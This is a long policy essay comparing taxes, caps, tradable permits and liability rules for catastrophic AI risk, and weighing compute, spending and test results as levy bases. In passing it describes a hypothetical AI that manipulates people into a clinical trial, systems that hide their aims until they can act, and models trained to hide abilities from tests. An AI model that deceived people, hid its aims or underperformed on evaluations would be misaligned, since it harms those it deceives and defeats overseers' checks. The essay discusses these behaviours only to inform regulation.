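Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that governments are not restricted to the two options compared so far, one fixed price and one fixed limit. If harm rises with the number of runs, the charge can rise with it. In the illustrative case where a cap did better, the government could charge $4 billion for the sixtieth run, $4.5 billion for the sixty-first and so on. Developers would then stop at about 62 runs if runs proved more valuable than expected and about 58 if they proved less valuable, the best result in each case.

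They point out that a cap is itself an extreme tax schedule, with no charge up to the limit and a prohibitive charge beyond it. Expected harm would have that shape only by coincidence. Uncertainty about harm does not change their conclusion, because the government can set the schedule equal to expected harm. The government also needs less information to set this schedule than to set a cap, because it does not have to know what runs are worth.

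Weitzman had considered such schedules and set them aside as expensive to draw up and hard to understand. Kaplow and Shavell reply that taxpayers can look up their income tax in a table. They also reject the argument that a cap is better in an emergency, since telling firms about a new limit is no quicker than telling them about a new rate.

Kaplow and Shavell's scheme is harder to run when several firms contribute to the same harm, because each firm's rate depends on what all the others do. They suggest adding up the total at the end of a short period, such as a week, and setting the rate then. But a frontier run takes much longer than a week to plan and carry out, and a developer would not want to learn the rate afterwards. A tax office could instead quote a rate when a developer registers a run and raise it for the next developer to register, though this might make developers rush to register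 first.

Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed a simpler mixture in 1976. The government issues a fixed number of tradable permits, sells more to anyone who will pay a ceiling price, and buys back unused ones at a floor price. In the illustrative case where harm rises by $0.5 billion a run, it could issue 60 permits, with a ceiling of $4.83 billion and a floor of $3.17 billion. Developers would buy about two more permits if runs proved more valuable than expected, and sell about two back if runs proved less valuable. This matches the best result exactly, but only because the example allows two possible surprises. With more possibilities, the government would need more price steps, and the mixture would come to resemble Kaplow and Shavell's schedule.

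A hybrid should do at least as well as a levy or a cap, because it can imitate either. If the ceiling is very high, it works as a cap. If the government issues very few permits, almost everyone pays the ceiling price, and it works as a tax. Pizer (1997), in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, estimated the gains for global climate policy, assuming gradual damage:

| Best version of each policy | Expected gain |
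|---|---|
| Tradable permits | $69 billion |
| Tax | $337 billion |
| Permits with a ceiling price | Slightly more than the tax |

In this model, the ceiling price also prevented most of the loss when the government set the emissions limit much too low. That would be useful for AI, since any limit on frontier runs is likely to be far from the right one.

With a ceiling price, the government also gives up control over the total. Murray, Newell and Pizer (2008), in *Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty*, propose limiting how many extra permits the government will sell, which restores a hard cap at a higher level. Someone who fears a threshold could accept a ceiling price on this condition. Developers might also welcome a floor and a ceiling, which would help them plan. *The Welfare Implications of Carbon Price Certainty* shows that firms waste money when they wrongly forecast permit prices,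 which is a point in favour of taxes, and that limits on the permit price reduce this waste.

### A regulator who plans for the worst

Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, favors caps even though the regulator in the model may use any tax schedule. The regulator knows the average harm per unit of an activity and how much people value the activity, but not whether those who value it most do more or less harm than others. The regulator therefore judges each policy by its result under the worst possible correlation between value and harm.

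Under these assumptions, the best policy for a harmful activity is a ceiling on how much of it each person or firm may do. Those below the ceiling pay nothing and face no other restriction. The effect of any tax depends on who chooses to pay it, and in the worst case the people who pay and carry on are the ones who do the most harm.

Kang also applies the argument to Weitzman's problem, where the industry-wide cost is uncertain and so is the harm, which is the same for every unit. Weitzman's formula favours a price here, but Kang's regulator again sets a fixed quantity. To see why, suppose harm averages $4 billion a run, but in the worst case it is $8 billion when runs prove more valuable than expected and zero when they prove less valuable. A levy of $4 billion then leads to 70 runs when each does $8 billion of harm and 50 when they do none.

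| Correlation between harm and value | Net value with a $4 billion levy | Net value with a cap of 60 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | $145 billion | $180 billion |
| None | $185 billion | $180 billion |
| Best case | $225 billion | $180 billion |

The cap gives the same average result whatever the correlation. A regulator who chooses it gives up $5 billion if there is no correlation, but avoids losing $35 billion in the worst case. If the regulator knew that harm was lower when the activity was more valuable, a uniform tax equal to the average harm would be best. Kang adds that gathering information is still worthwhile, since a regulator who learned more could do better than a cap.

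The assumption that the regulator knows the average harm fits AI worst, because experts disagree about how large that harm is. Depending on which illustrative estimate is right, the cap should be anywhere from zero to nearly 100 runs. Kang's argument supports a cap if the regulator is very cautious and unsure about the correlation, but it can't be used to decide where to set the cap.

### Proposals for AI

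Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026), combines a cap with a tax. Calero is unsure whether slowing down is or will be desirable, and asks how governments should do it if they decide to. The plan would limit each company's yearly computation for research and development. Just below the limit, companies would pay a tax at a rate that rises with their use. A separate cap on single training runs would stop a company from spending its whole allowance on one enormous model. By the one estimate Calero cites, final training runs take only about a tenth of a leading company's research computation, and most improvements in algorithms come from the rest.

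The limits would change as evidence came in, and a company could earn a higher one by showing that it could manage the added danger. Small companies would fall below the tax threshold. Calero prefers this to a six-month pause because chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so AI would catch up quickly afterwards. A pause that ended before AI neared dangerous abilities might therefore add no time for safety work when that work was most useful.

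Calero assigns the cap to risks that either cause a catastrophe or don't, and the tax to harms that grow smoothly, such as disruption to society. Calero confuses the outcome with its probability. Even if a catastrophe is all or nothing, its probability may rise smoothly with each increase in computation, and whether a tax or a cap is better depends on how fast that probability rises.

Calero has better arguments for a cap. If a government knows which level of computation it wants to prevent, it can forbid that level, whereas with a tax it would have to guess how much companies are willing to pay. That willingness will also grow as AI becomes more profitable, so a fixed tax slows them less each year. But a cap on each company restrains only the leaders and lets others catch up, and companies may split themselves up or relabel their research as customer service to avoid it.

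The plan as a whole resembles Kaplow and Shavell's rising schedule, with a charge that increases until it becomes prohibitive. A government that expected harm to rise steeply could start the tax earlier and make it steeper, which would make the exact position of the cap less important. Calero does not propose a tax rate or a cap level, and both would depend on the disputed probabilities.

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose tradable allowances for AI, but they aim to cut emissions, reward efficiency and help academics and small companies compete. Their scheme covers only inference, the computation used to answer users. They leave out training because they fear capping it would harm research. Each company would get free allowances equal to its computations multiplied by a benchmark for the power used per computation and an adjustment factor. Companies that used less power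 than the benchmark could sell their spare allowances or save them for later years.

Despite its name, the scheme would not firmly limit the amount of AI. Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company facing a price for allowances uses less computation, but the proof treats the company's allowance as fixed. Under their allocation rule, a company that doubled its computations would in time get about twice the allowances. This removes much of the incentive to compute less and leaves mainly an incentive to use less power per computation. Bornstein and Bedi also expect more competition to reduce the danger of a few companies controlling very powerful AI. But more competitors can also make a race more dangerous, as in the model of firms dividing their resources between speed and safety.

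A cap-and-trade scheme aimed at catastrophe would have to cover training and fix the total amount of computation. Calero points out that a unit of computation is more dangerous in frontier research than in a start-up. Trading would therefore cause a problem that carbon markets largely avoid. If the most reckless developer bid the most for permits, trade would move computation to where it did the most harm. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones when the things they regulate are not perfect substitutes.

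Letting developers save permits would be similarly risky, because they could use several years' worth on a single run. The economic case for saving permits is also weak in at least one simple model. In a later paper, Weitzman finds that either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always does better than letting firms save and borrow permits.

### How to tell whether risk rises smoothly

Tests of dangerous abilities could provide some evidence of how steeply the probability of catastrophe rises with each training run, though nobody can measure this directly. A developer could train a series of models with increasing amounts of computation, give them all the same tests and predict the next result before training the next model. If these predictions were usually right, a government could base a rising levy on them. If larger models repeatedly gained dangerous abilities that smaller ones showed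 no sign of, that would be evidence that the probability rises in jumps.

Danger could rise fairly suddenly even if test results improve smoothly. Suppose an attack has ten steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that completes each step half the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds about 35% of the time, and at 99% per step it succeeds about 90% of the time. Testers therefore need to measure complete tasks as well as the separate skills.

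AI that speeds up AI research could also cause a jump, because each improvement would make the next one come sooner. Calero suggests watching how much AI raises researchers' productivity, what share of a company's computation goes to its own research, and how fast scores on general measures of ability are growing. None of these would be a reliable trigger on its own. If progress kept accelerating, the harm from one more run could change a lot between revisions of a levy.

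Tests would be most useful to a regulator if they showed roughly where a threshold lay. In the illustrative case, crossing a threshold somewhere in the first 100 runs causes $400 billion of harm. Suppose tests narrowed its location to runs 56 to 65. Each of those ten runs would then carry an expected harm of $40 billion, more than any run is worth, and the first 55 would carry none, so a cap of 55 would be the obvious policy. Without such evidence, each of the 100 runs carries an expected harm of $4 billion, and the levy remains better.

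Regulators could also look for the correlation that determines whether a levy or a cap is better in Kang's model, by comparing how much developers are willing to spend on their AI systems with how those systems do in safety tests. A uniform levy would be supported if the most expensive systems were consistently safer for their ability, and a cap if the developers willing to spend most also took the greatest risks.

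Until such evidence exists, the choice depends partly on how near people think the danger is. Newell and Pizer suggest that a government might use a price while a threshold is far off and switch to a cap later, but should use a cap at once if the threshold is close. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years and people who expect it next century could therefore accept the same analysis and still want different instruments.

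## Developers who think the risk is small

A levy or a cap is based on the regulator's estimate of the risk. Liability relies on the developer's estimate, because a developer deciding what to build considers only the damages it expects to pay. This is an advantage for oil spills, since the tanker's owner knows the hull and the crew, but a weakness for AI if the developer wrongly thinks the danger is small.

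### Why the expected bill is too low

In the illustrative example, the regulator expects each frontier run to do $4 billion of harm. Suppose the developers think the risk is a hundredth as large and, for now, that they could pay any damages in full. They expect to pay $40 million in damages per run, so they carry out 99 runs instead of 60. If the regulator is right, this loses about $78 billion, almost as much as the $80 billion lost with no policy at all.

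No company could pay $4 quadrillion. A firm worth $1 trillion that accepts the regulator's one-in-a-million estimate expects to pay only $1 million. If it also thinks the risk is a hundredth as large, it expects to pay $10,000. The firm's limited assets reduce its expected payment 4,000-fold, and its lower estimate of the risk reduces it another hundredfold. Requiring the firm to hold more money against claims would offset some of the first reduction but none of the second.

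Liability also gives an advantage to the developers who worry least. Suppose, ignoring the limit on payment, that two developers want the same scarce chips for a run worth $5 billion. The one who expects to owe $4 billion can offer at most $1 billion extra for the chips, while the one who expects to owe $40 million can offer almost $5 billion extra.

With an advance charge of $4 billion, even a developer who is certain that AI is harmless stops at the sixtieth run. But developers may be right that the risk is small, and if the true harm is $40 million per run, the levy wastes the same $78 billion that their optimism would waste if the regulator were right.

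The law may also affect what a developer believes about the risk. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls after-the-fact liability alone inadequate and "in certain respects perverse", and stresses how heavily society relies on developers to discover the risks. A company that expects a court to ask what it knew about the risks has some reason not to investigate them.

### A model with hidden beliefs

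Guerreiro and colleagues build their model around this kind of disagreement. A developer can sell an AI algorithm over two periods. Each user benefits, but each also adds to a harm that falls on everyone, such as fraud or political polarisation, and nobody knows how large that harm is. The developer can limit sales in the first period, which makes them a test. The chance that the test reveals the size of the harm is

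*π = (m/k)^α*

where *m* is the number of users, *k* is the number that would guarantee an answer, and *α* is less than 1, so the first few users teach the most. The developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, who cannot observe how optimistic it is.

An example with invented figures shows how the policies compare. An algorithm has 100 million potential users. Using it is worth $100 per period to each of them, and the developer charges that full amount. If the algorithm is harmful, each user does $500 of damage to others per period. The regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that it is harmful, and the developer thinks 4%. The chance of learning whether the algorithm is harmful is the square root of the share of potential users who use it in the first period.

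The regulator estimates that the average user does $200 of harm, twice the benefit. A test on 9 million people is still worthwhile. It does $0.9 billion more harm than good on average, but it has a 30% chance of revealing the truth. There is a 60% chance that the truth is good news, which would allow a full release worth $10 billion, so the information is worth $1.8 billion. If the test reveals nothing, the regulator still wants to keep the algorithm off the market.

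Liability fails because the developer thinks harm is unlikely. It puts the probability at 4%, so it expects to pay $20 per user in damages. Since it collects $100 per user, it releases the algorithm to everyone at once.

An advance tax of $200 per user, the regulator's expected harm, prevents a full release, which would now lose money. The developer instead runs a test on 23 million paying users, more than the regulator wants. It is 96% sure that the results will be good, so it puts a higher value on getting them early. A tax of $260 would reduce the test to 9 million users. However, the right tax would be $233 for a developer who put the risk at 20%, and $200 for one who agreed with the regulator. The tax office can't set the tax by asking developers what they believe, because they would all claim to be worried in order to pay less.

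The model also needs a correction for harm to the developer itself, which an optimistic developer underestimates too. This correction matters much less, because the developer suffers at most as much as a single household.

Guerreiro and colleagues would regulate the test directly. The regulator either allows full release or limits the number of users in the first period, then approves or withdraws the algorithm based on what people have learned. It doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model wants to test on at least as many people as the limit allows. Financial regulators already use a similar method, the "regulatory sandbox", in which firms try out products on a limited number of customers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced it in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted it.

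### Testing the result

Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare using the regulator's beliefs. The table shows how much this matters in the invented example, counting both periods equally.

| Policy | Users in the first period | Net value if the regulator's 40% is right | Net value if the developer's 4% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | 100 million | −$4.0 billion | $17.6 billion |
| Advance tax of $200 | 23 million | $0.6 billion | $6.5 billion |
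| Compulsory limit, then approval | 9 million | $0.9 billion | $3.6 billion |

If the developer is right, the ranking is reversed. The model shows how a government should act on its own estimate, but it gives no reason to trust that estimate, which is what people disagree about in the case of AI catastrophe. Even if the regulator is right, the advance tax "fails" only by falling short of the best result, and it comes much closer to that result than liability does.

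Only a tax with a single rate per user falls short of the rule. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues describe a tax that achieves the same outcome as their rule. It takes nothing if the developer sells to the right number of people and all its revenue if it sells to any other number. In the invented example, a small step in the rate is enough. If the tax is $200 for each of the first 9 million users and $267 for each one after that, every developer stops at 9 million, including one who sees no risk at all. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's point that a cap is an extreme tax schedule.

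The second period no longer matters if a release cannot be reversed, as with a system that anyone can download and copy or one that might kill everyone during the test. The best policy in the model is then to permit algorithms whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. The main objection to the advance tax also disappears, because it depended on optimists overvaluing early information. A tax equal to the regulator's expected harm then gives every developer almost exactly the right incentive, however small it thinks the risk is, so the model gives little reason to prefer an approval system to a levy for extinction risks.

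The advance tax works less well for developers with little money. Guerreiro and colleagues consider firms that cannot pay more in a period than they earn from sales. For these firms, after-the-fact damages fail even if everyone agrees about the risk. An advance tax still leads to the right decision about full release in the second period, but firms test on too many people in the first. In the invented example, a firm with no other assets would pay the $100 it earned from each user and owe nothing more, so testing on everyone would cost it nothing. A leading AI company could pay the full $4.6 billion tax on 23 million users, but most start-ups could not.

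Two further assumptions favour the compulsory limit. The first is that the regulator knows what the algorithm is worth to users, whereas Weitzman's comparison of prices and caps assumes that officials do not know such values. The second concerns what developers know and believe relative to regulators. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides mostly agree about the risk.

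They also assume that no developer is more worried than the regulator. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A regulator less worried than they were might set a limit too high to restrain anyone.

### If everyone agrees about the risk

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, is more favourable to advance taxes. In the model, scientists choose which of two versions of a new technology to improve, and businesses choose which to use. Either version may be harmful, and people find out by using it. A tax equal to the expected harm leads businesses to choose the right version. With a further assumption about how research effort turns into results, it also leads scientists to work on the right version.

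The crucial difference is that everyone in Gans's model has the same beliefs. The two papers are consistent, since Guerreiro and colleagues also find that taxes can reach the best outcome when beliefs are shared. In their model, even damages charged after the harm do so if developers can pay. But people who have studied AI risk disagree too much for shared beliefs to be a safe assumption.

Gans also considers a government that can tax a version only once people know it is harmful, which may be more realistic politically. Some research and business then move to the untaxed version, which may be just as dangerous. Liability does at least as well as this limited tax because businesses also count the damages they might owe for the version whose harm is still uncertain. But they would count very little for it if they thought the harm was only a hundredth as likely as the regulator believed.

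A tax imposed only after harm is proven would be useless against an AI catastrophe, because the proof could be the catastrophe itself. Gans adds that the case for a ban becomes stronger if the harm is too large for any improvement in the technology to outweigh.

### Damages for disasters that almost happened

Some authors would redesign liability instead of replacing it. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Chen and Hua's *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2026) as a study of how to design liability for catastrophic risk. Weil, a law professor, wants courts to make developers pay for catastrophes that could have happened but did not.

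Weil imagines an AI system that is running a clinical trial and, unable to recruit enough people honestly, manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The developer can afford to compensate them, but a system that deceives people to reach its goal might have done far worse. Weil would have the court add punitive damages, beyond the victims' own losses, to cover the uninsurable risk the developer took. He would also make developers strictly liable, like people who keep tigers or use dynamite, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness.

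In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil gives the example of a system with a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001% chance of wiping out humanity. That amounts to about 8,100 expected deaths, or $81 billion at $10 million a life. Weil would have courts spread this sum over the smaller accidents the system might cause, putting more of it on accidents whose prevention would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

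The scheme works only if near-misses are frequent enough that firms can pay the punitive damages. In the illustrative example, each run does $4 billion of expected harm. If one run in 100 causes a near-miss, the damages have to average $400 billion, which a firm worth $1 trillion could pay. If only one run in 1,000 does, they have to average $4 trillion, which it could not. Because the catastrophe would cost 4,000 times what the firm is worth, there must be at least 4,000 near-misses for every catastrophe. Weil applies the same rule to the largest insurable loss. Punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times that loss if there are 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe, but only up to ten times if there are ten.

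The most dangerous systems may give the fewest warnings, because a capable system could hide its aims until it could achieve them. Weil acknowledges this problem and says that if warnings turn out to be unlikely, governments may need to approve systems before release, as they do drugs. He also worries that companies could fix the faults that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger.

Punitive damages for near-misses partly solve the problem of developers who doubt the risk. In the illustrative example, a developer may think a catastrophe is almost impossible but agree that one run in 100 will cause a near-miss. If it expects a jury to award $400 billion, it expects to pay $4 billion per run, even if it thinks the jury is foolish. But if it also thinks near-misses are 100 times less likely than the regulator does, it again expects to pay only $40 million. People can count near-misses,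 though, so experience could correct this belief before a catastrophe.

In the AXRP interview, Weil concedes that liability alone would not much worry Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who dismissed the danger of extinction. He would therefore also require developers to buy insurance, which would bring a more cautious party into the decision. He thinks disagreement is an even bigger problem for safety rules, because the officials who write them need to know what to do about the risk as well as how large it is. He doubts that any policy short of a ban would help if everybody reasonably but wrongly believed that a system was safe.

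Juries would also disagree about the risk. Weil replies that their awards can vary widely as long as they are not biased in one direction. This is true only if the developer can pay the largest awards. Suppose juries award $2 trillion in one near-miss out of five and nothing in the others. The average award is $400 billion, but a firm worth $1 trillion would pay only $200 billion on average.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) makes four objections to Weil's scheme. Punitive damages of this kind would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Accidents related to uninsurable risks may be hard to find. Courts would estimate that relationship ad hoc, without using all the available information. Finally, the signal to developers would be so indirect and noisy that they might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Trout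 prefers a compulsory fee for each training run, based on the run's risk, which developers would pay whether or not an accident had happened.

Weil largely agrees about the legal obstacles. American courts require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and he doesn't expect them to drop this requirement, though state legislatures could. Even if they did, Trout's point about lawyers would still apply, because a developer facing a $400 billion award would have good reason to spend billions disputing the jury's estimate, and the prospect of winning would weaken its incentive to be careful.

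Weil once campaigned for a carbon tax and still likes Pigouvian taxes in general. For AI, he wants to charge for misalignment (a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend), but he thinks nobody can measure it well enough before an accident. He argues that if officials could measure a system's risk in advance, they could simply decide whether to allow it, though he admits that a tax might still be useful if they were unsure of the benefits. This concession matters because officials rarely know what a training run is worth, and a levy leaves that judgement to the developers.

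### What liability bills would change

Recent American proposals would make it easier for victims to win in court. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The bill would presumably cover a case like Weil's clinical trial, in which the system did something neither its maker nor its user wanted.

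The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for American states in July. The bill would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. It would also allow class actions and cancel contracts that force others to cover a developer's losses.

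According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the AI LEAD Act would instead apply product liability law to AI systems, including the rules on defective design. Weil expects this kind of law to achieve less than strict liability would. A victim who claims a design was defective usually has to show that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody knows how to build a safe system.

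The Future of Life Institute expects strict liability to give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. That is plausible for accidents that a developer expects and can afford. But making lawsuits easier to win does not raise a developer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe or its ability to pay for one. Unless courts also award damages for near-misses, even a firm that is certain to lose every lawsuit risks no more than its total assets.

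## What to charge: compute, spending, use or test results

In the illustrative example, the levy is the same $4 billion for every frontier run. Real runs differ in how dangerous they are, and a tax office can only tell them apart by a proxy, such as the amount of computation used. Developers may find ways to reduce the proxy without reducing the danger.

### The best single rate

*Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* (Diamond, 1973) shows that if officials can charge only one rate, it should equal a weighted average of the harm each person causes, rather than a simple average. Each person's weight is proportional to how much that person cuts back when the price rises.

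Suppose a careful developer's runs each do $2 billion of expected harm and a reckless developer's runs each do $6 billion. Each $1 billion increase in the levy per run makes the careful developer drop eight runs and the reckless one drop two. The best single rate is then $2.8 billion. If the reckless developer dropped eight and the careful one two, the best rate would be $5.2 billion. A levy reduces harm only by stopping runs, so the harm from runs that would go ahead anyway should not affect the rate.

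Diamond's rule holds when people respond only to the price. He studied congestion, where a charge that keeps some drivers off a road makes the road more attractive to everyone else. If the drivers who do the most harm ignore the price but respond strongly to the extra space, the best charge is lower. It can even be zero or negative, according to Struyven's MIT course notes, *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (2012).

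An AI race could work the same way. In the illustrative case, suppose the careful developer drops eight runs, and the reckless one gets more chips and customers as a result and adds three. The levy then prevents $16 billion of harm from the careful developer's runs but causes $18 billion from the reckless developer's. A uniform rate is therefore risky if the most dangerous developers are also the least sensitive to cost.

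### How much a proxy captures

*The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2020) provides a simple way to calculate how much of a tax's gain is lost by taxing a proxy for harm. An analyst plots the harm from each product against the proxy and finds the straight line that fits best. Under certain conditions, the best tax on the proxy follows this line, and the share of the variation in harm that the line explains (R²) equals the share of the ideal tax's gain that the proxy tax achieves. Both gains are measured from a uniform tax equal to average harm, not from no tax.

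Suppose the 100 runs in the example fall into four groups of 25, and within each group, each successive run is worth $0.4 billion less than the one before.

| Group | Compute per run | Harm per run | Best levy based on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 unit | $1 billion | $1.6 billion |
| B | 2 units | $5 billion | $3.2 billion |
| C | 3 units | $3 billion | $4.8 billion |
| D | 4 units | $7 billion | $6.4 billion |

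The best-fitting line gives a levy of $1.6 billion per unit of compute, with an R² of 0.64. The welfare-loss formula gives a total loss across the four groups of $25 billion under a uniform levy of $4 billion and $9 billion under the compute levy. The ideal levy has no loss, so moving from the uniform levy to the compute levy achieves $16 billion of a possible $25 billion gain, or 64%. Compared with having no levy, which would lose $105 billion, the uniform levy achieves 76% of the possible gain and the compute levy 91%. A proxy with a low R² can still be much better than no levy, provided the average rate is right.

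The conditions are strict. The model assumes a competitive market with no other failures, no technological change and a fixed list of products. In the 2018 working paper, Jacobsen and colleagues state three more assumptions:

- The harm from one more unit of each product does not change with the tax.
- The effect of each tax on the demand for each product is constant over the range between the ideal tax and the actual one.
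- The errors in the tax are uncorrelated with how strongly demand for each product responds to its own price. For pairs of products, the two errors multiplied together are also uncorrelated with how strongly the price of one affects demand for the other.

When fitting the line, the analyst can give more weight to products whose buyers respond more strongly to price, much as in Diamond's rule.

In one of their applications, the proxy is a car's fuel economy and the harm is the carbon dioxide it emits over its lifetime. R² is only 0.29, because some models travel much further than others before they are scrapped. In another, they find that a tax based on older, less accurate fuel-economy tests could still achieve more than 95% of the ideal gain.

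A levy on AI computation would probably violate every one of these assumptions, so R² would overstate what the levy achieves. The levy would encourage developers to get more ability, and perhaps more danger, out of each operation. Errors in the rate could be far too large for a straight-line approximation. Developers could also switch between close substitutes that the levy treats very differently, such as a large model and a smaller one that reasons for longer.

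No one can observe the harm the analyst would have to plot, but experts could estimate how dangerous models are relative to each other. If one expert's estimates are all 100 times another's, both get the same R² for each possible tax base, so they could agree on what to tax while disagreeing about the rate.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States has long charged for a catastrophic risk using a crude proxy, a nuclear reactor's thermal capacity, which is the heat output its licence allows. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 140.7 Fees*, reactor operators pay for the government's promise to cover part of the cost of an accident. For promises of between $400 million and $500 million, the fee is $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity. The rate falls in steps to $6 for promises below $100 million, with a minimum fee of $100 a year per reactor.

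The operator of a reactor licensed for 3 million kilowatts would pay $90,000 a year in the top band. That would be a fair premium for $500 million of cover if the chance of a full payout were about 1 in 5,600 a year. The fee would be half as much for a reactor half as powerful, but it would not depend on how well the reactor was run. Trout concludes that the fee can have influenced only one safety choice, the maximum power an operator chose when first designing the plant.

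A related rule, in the version on the legal website Chan Robles, sets the private cover that some reactors need at $185 per thermal kilowatt, multiplied by a factor for population. The population factor ties the amount more closely to the possible harm, since an accident near a city would hurt more people, but the rule still doesn't reward careful operation. An AI levy could similarly charge more per unit of compute if the developer planned to let anyone download the model. To reward care, it would also need some measure of what the developer does to prevent accidents.

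### Eight levy bases compared

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, since nobody has measured how closely any of these bases follows the risk of catastrophe.

| Levy base | Link to risk | Ease of measurement | Main ways to avoid it | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Moderate, and weakening | Fairly easy | Splitting runs, copying stronger models | Better algorithms, more computation during use |
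| Effective compute | Better, if the adjustment is right | Hard | Hiding improvements in algorithms | Secrecy about methods |
| Total research compute | Moderate | Harder than for single runs | Relabelling research as customer service | Fewer experiments, including safety experiments |
| Training data | Weak to moderate | Moderate | Reusing or condensing data | Smaller, richer datasets |
| Development spending | Weak | Fairly easy | Shifting costs to other companies | Cutting any cost, including safety staff |
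| Tokens sold | Weak | Moderate | Miscounting, running models privately | Using models internally |
| Revenue | Weak | Easy | Shifting sales between companies | Giving models away or keeping them internal |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Potentially the strongest | Hard | Training models to hide abilities | Removing dangerous abilities, or hiding them |

Training compute has an advantage over most of the other options because a developer can register a run and pay the levy before starting it. Lawmakers are also already familiar with the measure. Irwin and colleagues point out that both the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it as a proxy for a model's capability and risk.

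### What weakens training compute

The amount of computation needed for a given ability keeps falling as algorithms improve. Many estimates of how fast it falls measure prices instead, so they are easy to misread. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a September 2026 report from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five sets of tests had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Some costs fell faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares two OpenAI models that each scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science. The first cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later the second cost 0.04 cents a question.

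A price can fall because algorithms need fewer operations, because chips perform each operation more cheaply, or because competition reduces profit margins. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) try to separate these causes using data from April 2024 to late 2025. They find that the price of achieving a given test score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. To exclude the effect of competition, they look only at models that anyone may download and run, whose prices should stay close to cost. They then divide by the fall in hardware prices and attribute the remaining improvement, about threefold a year, to algorithms.

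Both estimates concern running a model, not training one. If training followed the same trends, the choice between charging for compute and charging for spending would make a large difference. Suppose the levy for training a model to a given level of ability is $4 billion today. If the rate per operation stays the same and the number of operations needed falls threefold a year, the levy for the same ability will be about $440 million in two years. If the levy is instead a fixed percentage of spending and costs fall 13-fold a year, it will be about $24 million.

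The decline may be even faster for developers catching up with others. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, suggests that the compute needed to match an existing ability could fall about 60-fold a year. A commenter calculates yearly falls of 16- to 26-fold from the post's results for several levels of ability. The post leaves out proprietary models because reliable compute figures for them are not available, and this omission probably makes its estimate too low, according to the post.

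Growth in computation offsets some of this for the leaders. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of recent findings, reports that Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year. A fixed rate per operation could therefore collect more and more from frontier developers but very little from followers. This would be acceptable if the danger came mainly from being first, but not if any developer with a sufficiently capable model could cause a catastrophe.

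In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a more capable one, which can give it some of that model's abilities with much less computation. Gundlach and colleagues mention distillation as a possible reason why prices fell fastest for the best models, by about 31-fold a year in their highest group compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. Even if the levy on each copy is almost nothing, regulators could account for copies by charging the original developer for those its training run will make possible, but someone would have to predict what those copies will do.

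A third weakness is that models can also improve by using more computation while they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI reportedly spent $3,000 running a model to get a breakthrough score on a reasoning test. They find that the cost of running standard tests has stayed level or risen despite falling prices, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A levy on training would not cover this growth, and a levy on all computation would cover only part of it.

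Finally, a company may keep its strongest models for itself. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. A levy on training compute would charge the company for training an internal model, but not for using it afterwards, even to develop a successor.

### Wider and better-adjusted measures of compute

A levy on total research compute would cover the experiments behind a frontier training run, and these experiments use most of a leading company's research compute. It would also remove the incentive to split one large run into several smaller ones. But the tax office would have to separate the compute used for research from the compute used to serve customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and an outsider can't easily tell how much of that went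 to research.

Trout would charge for effective compute instead. A government agency would estimate how much algorithms had improved and multiply the number of operations by that factor. This corrects the main defect of raw compute, but the factor is uncertain. If the agency assumes efficiency improves threefold a year and the true figure is 16-fold, it will underestimate effective compute by a factor of 28 after two years.

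Developers also improve their methods at different speeds and keep the best ones secret. If the agency used an industry average, a developer with an unusually good algorithm would pay too little. If it set a separate factor for each developer, developers would have a reason to reveal even less.

### Data, spending, tokens and revenue

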